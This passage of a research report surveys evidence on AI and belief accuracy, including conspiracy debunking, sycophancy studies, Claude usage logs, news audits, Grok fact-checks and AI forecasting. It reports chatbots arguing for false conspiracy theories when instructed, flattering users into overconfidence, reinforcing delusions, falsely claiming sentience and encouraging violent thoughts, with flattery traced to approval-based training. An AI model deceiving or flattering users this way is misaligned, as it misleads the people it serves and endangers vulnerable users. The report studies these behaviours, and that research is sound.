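Only the last version was clearly worse than the standard one. The experiment was too small to detect modest differences among the others, but its results make it unlikely that any of them lost more than half of the effect. A friendly conversation therefore matters much less than relevant evidence. Even a single message that answered a participant's own reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people could do equally well with the same evidence available, but few know enough about every theory they might meet.

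Two other studies tested harder cases. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* found that conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced such beliefs among 1,224 Americans, and improved attitudes towards Jews among those whose attitudes had been unfavourable. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) looked at events so recent that little reliable information existed. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the study's 1,514 participants believed conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The chatbot reduced belief even though it admitted when the evidence was insufficient.

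### Planting false beliefs with the same method

In all of these trials, the researchers told the AI to argue against the theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of telling it to argue in favour of the theory. They recruited 3,996 Americans, asked each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a fall in belief nearly always meant a gain in accuracy.

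| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The numbers are average changes in belief, in points. Most models could mislead people when told to about as well as they could correct them when told to. In the first experiment, people found the AI's arguments stronger and more informative when it was promoting the theory. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more among those the AI had misled.

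When told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. The other three new models nearly always complied, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. Developers can therefore build models that resist such instructions, but ordinary safeguards did not guarantee that they would.

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than 60% without significantly weakening its corrections. In about 15% of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and omitting the context. Checking each claim separately would therefore miss some deception. Similarly, a flattering chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model could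 mislead people by selecting only true evidence. The instruction also wouldn't stop someone who wanted to deceive people, because they could leave it out.

After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to be corrected so promptly and thoroughly. Because the researchers corrected everyone immediately, they could not find out how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

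People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. After they heard arguments against a theory, the share who would support it in a social media post fell by 24 percentage points. After they heard arguments for it, the share rose by at most 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. If people behave this way online, false beliefs may spread less easily than the changes in private belief suggest. But the posts were only an exercise, and a propagandist could also have AI write posts.

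### Experiments on flattery

A chatbot can also make people's beliefs less accurate without being told to persuade anyone, because sycophancy, or flattery, supports whatever they already think. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the models endorsed 47% of a set of deceptive, immoral or illegal actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

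In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues compared flattering AI answers about personal conflicts with less flattering ones. A single interaction with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. The study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), offers one explanation, that flattering answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The experiments measured what people said they would do, so the effect on their actual relationships could be smaller. But one conversation reduced people's willingness to consider that they were in the wrong, and that willingness is close to what this report calls error correction.

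The evidence on political beliefs is similar. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four models and four political topics. Participants first stated their position on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were of it, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Talking to a flattering chatbot made them more extreme and more certain in their views. They also came to rate themselves more favourably compared with others, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. The work had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost reported on it.

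An extreme opinion about gun control is not necessarily mistaken, so the increase in extremity doesn't itself show a loss of accuracy. The increase in certainty is more worrying, because a chatbot's agreement is no evidence that a person is right if the chatbot agrees with everyone.

People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments nevertheless rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more likely to say they would use it again. Rathje and colleagues warn of people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI". In the trials where conversations with a chatbot corrected conspiracy beliefs, researchers chose the chatbot. People who choose for themselves may avoid chatbots that would contradict them, which limits what we can expect from such conversations.

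### Why training on approval produces flattery

Users' preference for flattery also helps to explain why chatbots flatter them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) attributes the flattery partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard stage of chatbot training. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high predicted ratings.

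Training a chatbot on human ratings works well when people can recognise the better answer. But suppose a person believes something false and has to choose between an answer that agrees with her and one that corrects her. If the correction convinces her 40% of the time, she will prefer the agreeable answer the other 60%. A chatbot that maximises its expected rating will then agree with mistaken users like her every time, because agreement is more likely to be preferred. Training can therefore turn a mild human preference for agreement into a much stronger tendency in the chatbot.

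Developers can reduce the problem by using raters who know the subject or can check the facts, and by penalising agreement with false statements. They have less reason to do so if they judge their product by users' ratings or how often people come back, since both were higher for flattering systems in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Similarly, when Hackenburg and colleagues selected replies for their power to change minds in a 2025 study, accuracy fell, although nobody had asked for false claims.

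### Whether people will learn to discount AI arguments

There is little evidence so far for the common claim that people will learn to be sceptical of AI persuasion, as they have of advertising. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds did not significantly weaken the effect of its arguments against conspiracy theories. People whose trust in AI was well below average still lowered their belief in the theories by about 11 points more than the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The speaker's identity may not matter much either way. In *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, an experiment with 955 people, the arguments also worked when people thought they came from a human.

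The best evidence for the reply comes from the experiments in which AI promoted and corrected conspiracy theories. Frequent users of AI changed their beliefs less than other people did. They might have learned caution from experience, but they were not assigned to use AI often, so they may have differed from other people in other ways.

Caution also has a drawback, as it did with AI advice. In the same experiments, people who trusted AI less were harder to move towards the truth as well as away from it. The participants who talked with debaters, canvassers and AI systems could hardly tell false claims from true ones. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

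People might get better with practice at telling honest chatbots from dishonest ones. A good test would have them talk with both kinds over several months, tell them afterwards which ones had misled them, and check whether they improved. Shaw and Nave's participants did reject more wrong answers when they earned money for accuracy and learned the right answer immediately. Outside a laboratory, people may not find out for years, if ever, that a political or historical claim was false.

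## Evidence from AI systems in everyday use

In the persuasion experiments, researchers paid people to have one conversation, usually on an assigned topic. Records of everyday use show what people ask AI systems without being paid, including questions about marriages, illnesses and suspicions that no researcher would assign.

Evidence from everyday use of AI comes in several kinds. Companies' usage logs contain the conversations themselves. Auditors ask AI systems questions and check the answers. Surveys and traffic data show how many people get information from AI and whether they then read the sources. Case reports describe a few people in detail, usually people who have come to harm.

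None of this evidence easily establishes cause, because people choose whether and how to use AI. A man who asks a chatbot every night whether his neighbours are spying on him probably suspected them already. His chat log can show that the chatbot agreed with him, but not what he would have believed without it. Audits can find wrong answers, but they don't measure whether anyone believed them. If a news site loses readers after a search engine introduces AI summaries, those readers may have been leaving for video anyway. An AI company could settle some of these questions by changing its system for randomly chosen users and following them afterwards, but outside researchers usually can't run such experiments.

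### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and rated each of these three risks as none, mild, moderate or severe.

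| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Share rated severe | Share with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

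The last column covers cases where, for example, a user acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. One user said of such a message, "it wasn't me".

Severe risks to beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. But they expect rates to differ between companies because chatbots behave differently and attract different users.

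The rate of risk also varied widely by subject. At least one moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use. The overall average therefore greatly understates the risk for someone who asks for advice about her marriage.

When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it did so most often by emphatically agreeing with what they already thought, commonly about another person's motives, and rarely by inventing facts. Users sought this agreement and built on it, and most of these conversations escalated. This resembles the spiral in Chandra and colleagues' model of a flattering chatbot, although nobody can tell from the logs how far the same users would have gone without Claude.

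The rates are rough because Claude also did the rating, partly to protect users' privacy. More than 95% of its ratings were within one step of people's ratings on the four-step scale, but that is a lenient test because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Small errors also matter a great deal when counting something rare. If Claude wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. Undercounting is likely too, because an initial screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and many people who regret following advice never go back to tell the chatbot.

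We also can't tell from the ratings whether Claude made its users' beliefs more or less accurate overall. A conversation in which it corrected a false belief got the same rating, "none", as one in which no false belief came up.

### The rise over time and users' ratings

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The company keeps these for longer than ordinary conversations. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the rise.

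The rise could still reflect a change in who gives ratings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are troubling and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model reduces those complaints to 100, the total falls to 700, and the troubling share rises from 5% to about 7% even though the number of troubling conversations hasn't changed. Users may also have become more willing to discuss private problems. The increase coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to those models.

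Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, even when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, probably because users in those conversations often expressed regret. People seem to have noticed when they acted against their own judgement, but not when they came to believe something false. A company that relies on ratings to find its chatbot's mistakes is therefore likely to miss many that leave users with false beliefs.

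In the laboratory, people also rated flattering answers more highly, but this preference may not carry over fully into training. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's models of human preferences to select among Claude's answers to 360 artificial prompts, the share of distorting answers neither rose nor fell much.

### Delusions that chatbots reinforced

Case reports describe the worst outcomes in much more detail. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. The researchers reached some of them through the Human Line Project, a support group, and the press had already covered some. One user discussed supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics with the chatbot, then tried to found a church and wrote as a prophet. Another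 believed the AI was sentient and died by suicide while messaging it.

An AI system labelled the messages, and it agreed with the researchers about as much as they agreed with one another. It marked more than 80% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. About 16% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

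These figures show that chatbots took an active part in the delusions, but not that they started them. Moore and colleagues included only logs with evidence of delusion, so they had no ordinary conversations for comparison. If chatbots flatter everyone in 80% of messages, flattery can't by itself explain why these 19 people became deluded and others didn't. Applying the same labels to equally long conversations from other users would help to test this. People also had delusions about technology long before chatbots. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 psychiatric work describing patients who believed an "influencing machine" was acting on them through invisible wires. Without chatbots, some of the users might have become deluded about something else, but a chatbot, unlike an imaginary machine, can reply and agree with them.

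How common such cases are is still largely unknown. Moore and colleagues cite a review by Olsen and others of a large set of psychiatrists' notes, which found 38 patients who indicated that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health. Psychiatrists may not have asked other patients about chatbots, and people who never saw a psychiatrist would not appear in the notes. The 0.076% figure from Claude doesn't measure how many people are affected, because it counts conversations, and one person in a long spiral could account for dozens of them. It also includes invented information as well as delusions. A better estimate would come from following a large group of users and a group of similar non-users, and comparing how many in each developed delusions for the first time.

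### Audits of answers about the news

Chatbots also make mistakes that don't involve flattery. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists rate about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The journalists, from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, worked in 14 languages and rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context.

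| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem | 81% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Major accuracy problem | 20% |

The first of these figures comes from the Pew Research Center. According to the EBU's press release, the major accuracy problems included invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming each assistant gave the same number of answers, so how often users encountered significant problems depended a good deal on which assistant they chose.

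The 45% includes answers with sourcing problems, such as one that reports an event correctly but credits the wrong newspaper, so it is not the share of answers that were false. The 20% is the more relevant figure for current accuracy. Sourcing matters more for correcting errors, because readers need to know where a claim came from to check it.

The audit also didn't compare the AI systems with people, so it doesn't show how often a hurried journalist's summary or a reader's own search would have had the same faults. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because they compete with AI companies for audiences and want governments to hold those companies to account, though they did publish their criteria.

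The EBU and the BBC don't appear to have repeated the audit in 2026. The EBU still relied on the 2025 figures when it called for enforceable rules on AI-generated news that July (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The BBC and EBU reported some improvement between the BBC's first study, in February 2025, and the larger one that October, so the 2025 error rates may well be higher than those of current systems. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (2026) reports that a Polish organisation that studies newspaper readership repeated the test in Polish and presented similar results in January 2026.

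Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* (2026) describes a smaller test of how well chatbots source news. Every day for a month, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for Quebec's five most important news events, with a link to at least one article for each. Of the 839 links he received, 311 led to an actual article, and only 142, about one in six of the total, led to an article that the chatbot had described accurately. The test used one prompt about one region's news, and chatbots may do better on stories that hundreds of outlets cover.

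### How many people get news from AI

These errors matter more when more people see them. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its *Digital News Report 2026*. The share who used AI chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the University of Oxford. Press Gazette notes that it did not rise in the UK or the US.

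The institute then surveyed 18,921 people in nine countries in August and September for its *Generative AI and News Report 2026*. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026) reports that half of them used generative AI every week, but only 8% used it for news. In the six countries with earlier figures, weekly use for news rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% and then 9%. In the US it was 12%, about the same as CNN's online reach.

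British figures look much higher, but Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, asked about use in the past month instead of the past week, so its survey also counts people who use AI for news only occasionally. *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (Ofcom, 2026) puts the share of UK adults who used AI for news at 21%, and *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) gives 37% for those aged 25 to 34.

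Many more people see AI-generated information without asking for it. In the nine-country survey, 57% had come across AI in a search engine in the past week. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 20% had seen an AI bullet-point summary on a news site. People who never use chatbots can therefore still read AI summaries.

Readers could catch some errors by opening the sources, but few say they do. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 4% say they regularly click through, while Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click on links. The word "regularly" may explain much of the difference. Both figures rely on people remembering a trivial action, so click records would be better evidence.

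AI also seems to take people away from search engines more than from news sites. In the nine-country survey, the share of generative AI users who said they now used search engines less was 13 percentage points higher than the share who said they used them more. For news sites, the difference was 3 points. These figures are again self-reported, and even exact traffic data wouldn't show whether someone who read only the summary would otherwise have read the article or skipped the story.

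A rough calculation combines the audit with the surveys. Suppose that 8% of adults ask an AI about the news each week, that each asks five questions, and that 20% of answers contain a major inaccuracy, independently of one another. Then 67% of these users, or about 5% of all adults, would receive at least one such answer a week. Fewer would believe it, and fewer still would change a decision because of it, but neither the audit nor the surveys measured how many.

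### AI-written text and seeded propaganda

The same distinction matters even more for AI-written articles and posts, because they now cost so little to produce. A site that publishes 10,000 AI-written articles with an average of two readers each reaches fewer people than one article with 50,000 readers. If 1% of readers change their minds, the site persuades 200 people and the single article persuades 500. The number of AI-written pages is therefore a poor measure of their influence, although a large number can make reliable pages harder to find.

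The volume of misinformation can still be very visible in a crisis. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes a flood of misinformation in June 2025 that mixed AI-generated footage of fake strikes with recycled videos of earlier wars. Since people could mislead others with old videos alone, researchers would have to compare how many people saw and believed each kind to find out what AI added.

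Seeded propaganda doesn't need human readers at first. A government or company can publish articles hoping that AI systems will train on them or find them in a search, then repeat their claims in a neutral tone. This misleads a user only if the system picks up the article, the user asks a question that brings it up, the system repeats the claim without a warning, and the user believes it.

An auditor who asks an AI system about an obscure rumour may get a propagandist's version simply because nobody else has written about it, but few ordinary users may ever ask about it. A good audit would therefore weight its questions by how often people ask them. It would also include similar false claims that no propagandist had planted, since AI systems sometimes repeat those too.

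Roy's test shows that the first steps are at least possible. In 18% of cases, the chatbots invented a source or linked to something other than a news site, such as a government page or a lobbying group. The linked pages may have been accurate and published for ordinary reasons, but a chatbot that offers a lobbying group as a news source gives such groups a chance to influence its users.

### Fact-checks on request

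People also use AI to protect themselves from falsehoods. On the social network X, anyone can reply to a post and ask xAI's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. Grok usually answers in public within seconds.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks made to Grok or Perplexity, a rival AI system, between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time, so the bots were somewhat worse than a second professional would have been. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly were not significantly worse. In another version of the analysis, on 188 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, and they agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

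In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. The two bots flatly contradicted each other on 13.6% of the posts that both rated, so people who choose a fact-checker based on their politics will sometimes get opposite answers.

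Many of the posts that people ask Grok to check are probably true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true. Most tools against misinformation deal only with false claims, but people also make mistakes by rejecting true ones, and Grok can reassure them that a true claim is true.

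These verdicts are Grok's own, so the 51.4% isn't a measure of its accuracy. As a check, Wack and Warren gave a sample of the posts to Perplexity. Among the posts it could resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This makes it unlikely that Grok was answering at random, but it is weaker evidence that Grok was right, because two AI systems can make the same mistake, especially if they find the same articles. Grok's answers were also hard to check, since only 30% named a source or gave a link.

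Fact-checks again reached fewer people than their number suggests. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, of which 18% were requests to verify a claim. Most users had called on Grok only once, and its answers rarely reached anyone except the person who asked. By contrast, a Community Notes correction appears under the post, where every reader can see it. Wack and Warren found such notes on only 3.3% of the posts that users had asked Grok about, but those posts had 5.3% of the likes.

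Grok could therefore do some harm if it discouraged people from writing notes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a study in which Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how many notes people would write, rate and request in the three months after it. All three numbers were significantly lower than projected. The timing suggests that Grok may have contributed, but three months is a short period in which to identify a trend, and other changes on X could also explain the fall. Renault and colleagues saw a similar decline but didn't claim that Grok had caused it.

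AI has also begun to write the notes. According to Indicator, automated writers produced about 11% of the notes that users rated helpful in December 2025 and about 18% in early January. Unlike Grok's replies, these notes have already passed a vote by human raters.

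## How well people have forecast AI progress

By the time researchers publish a study of AI in everyday use, developers have often replaced the systems it describes. People who make decisions about AI therefore depend heavily on forecasts. A government considering limits on models with expert knowledge of viruses needs some idea of how much next year's models would help an amateur. A university planning a four-year degree has to guess what AI will be able to do by the time its students graduate. Enough such forecasts have now resolved to show some of the mistakes people make.

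### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. It says participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

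By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
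| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, the superforecasters by more. How badly this reflects on them depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved. If they always rose or fell together, the chance of all four would be that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. So the results favour the experts' view of AI by a factor of somewhere between 4 and 65, probably nearer the low end.

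Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Both experts and superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did worse. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps the experts expected faster technological change in general, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

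Participants forecast much more accurately than educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen, so their success doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the olympiad result.

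### Benchmark forecasts since then

An experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were furthest off, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were best calibrated.

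*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast after the survey closed but before the institute published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

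A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, but none had solved more than one. Five out of 15 is consistent with a true success rate between about 12% and 62%, so ability may have risen less than the score did. The forecast was still too low, because it was a forecast of the score.

The panel's next notable forecast looks too low so far, but it is too early to judge. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters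 and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the increase that experts expected by December had happened before the survey closed. The experts' forecast will still prove accurate if METR measures little further progress by December.

Forecasts that resolve early give a biased picture of a panel's record. A forecast of the year's highest score can be proved too low at any time, but it cannot be proved too high until the year ends. Suppose a panel makes ten such forecasts, of which five will prove too low and five too high. By June, AI may have passed two of the low ones, but none of the high ones can have been proved wrong yet, so the panel will seem to err only on the low side. The olympiad question had a similar bias because it asked what year AI would succeed, and such a question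 resolves early only if AI succeeds early.

A survey of 421 people avoids this problem, because all its questions concerned the end of 2025. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares the survey's median forecasts with the results.

| | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
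| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

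Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. These forecasters were predicting over a shorter period than the tournament's participants, and some had already seen OpenAI's o3 model raise the FrontierMath score to 24%. Most also followed AI closely, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this to happen later forecast about as accurately, so that expectation doesn't explain the group's accuracy.

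### A dispute about what a forecast meant

In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group in its summary.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to that description. In the full survey, some superforecasters said they expected an early win because of the benchmark's design. Their doubts about the human baseline and the questions were the same ones Good Judgment later raised about the parity claim. They also said that one of the many AI entrants might pass by luck. The institute's summary mentioned disagreement about the significance of such a win but left out these reasons.

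Good Judgment's point seems right, although it doesn't change the dates. "Bullish" describes the score superforecasters expected, not their opinion of AI's judgement. They may even have been too cautious about the score, since AI systems had probably drawn level by July.

### Expecting too much practical help

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about a trial of AI help in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use leading AI models.

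Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virology expert | 30% | 40% |
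| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The trial's designers were more optimistic than the typical forecaster and had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%.

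Forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with AI. Their median forecast was 27%, or about 21 people, but only four succeeded. It is less clear that they were wrong about AI's relative effect. Their medians imply that AI would slightly more than double the success rate, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of about a quarter of the internet-only rate to 2.6 times it. However, a rough calculation from the same data puts the absolute gain at no more than about six percentage points, which rules out the 15 points that the medians imply.

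The AI group also got further through the work, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues estimated AI's benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, but they could not rule out no benefit. The trial therefore found that AI helped less than people expected, but it does not show that AI was useless.

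Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision seems reasonable after a single trial that had few successes and used models that were already ageing. Forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, but nobody appears to have published such a repeat.

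Experts also overestimated how much AI would help experienced programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Machine-learning experts expected AI to cut the time by 38%, and economists by 39%, but it increased the time by 19%. The developers had forecast a 24% reduction, and after finishing they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

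Some of this error may have been about timing. METR (2026), which ran the trial, later estimated that AI reduced the time returning developers took by 18% (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the time new recruits took by 4%. METR considers these figures unreliable because the developers and tasks left out of the later study may be those that AI helps most.

### What the errors have in common

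Forecasters may have made both errors because they paid too little attention to similar past cases. Benchmark scores had been rising quickly, and Epoch AI attributes the low Cybench forecast partly to people who didn't extend the trend. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science. Starting from the base rate, as forecasting training recommends, would have raised the benchmark forecasts and lowered those for the trials.

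Extending past trends would not have corrected every forecast. Many people who forecast AI revenue already did this, typically assuming two- or threefold growth a year. Epoch AI calculates that even threefold growth from an up-to-date starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

Another possibility is that people treat a test score as a measure of usefulness. A model can answer virology questions well and still be a poor guide for a beginner in a laboratory. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences. This could explain why people expected too much of AI in the trials, but not why they expected too little of it on the benchmarks.

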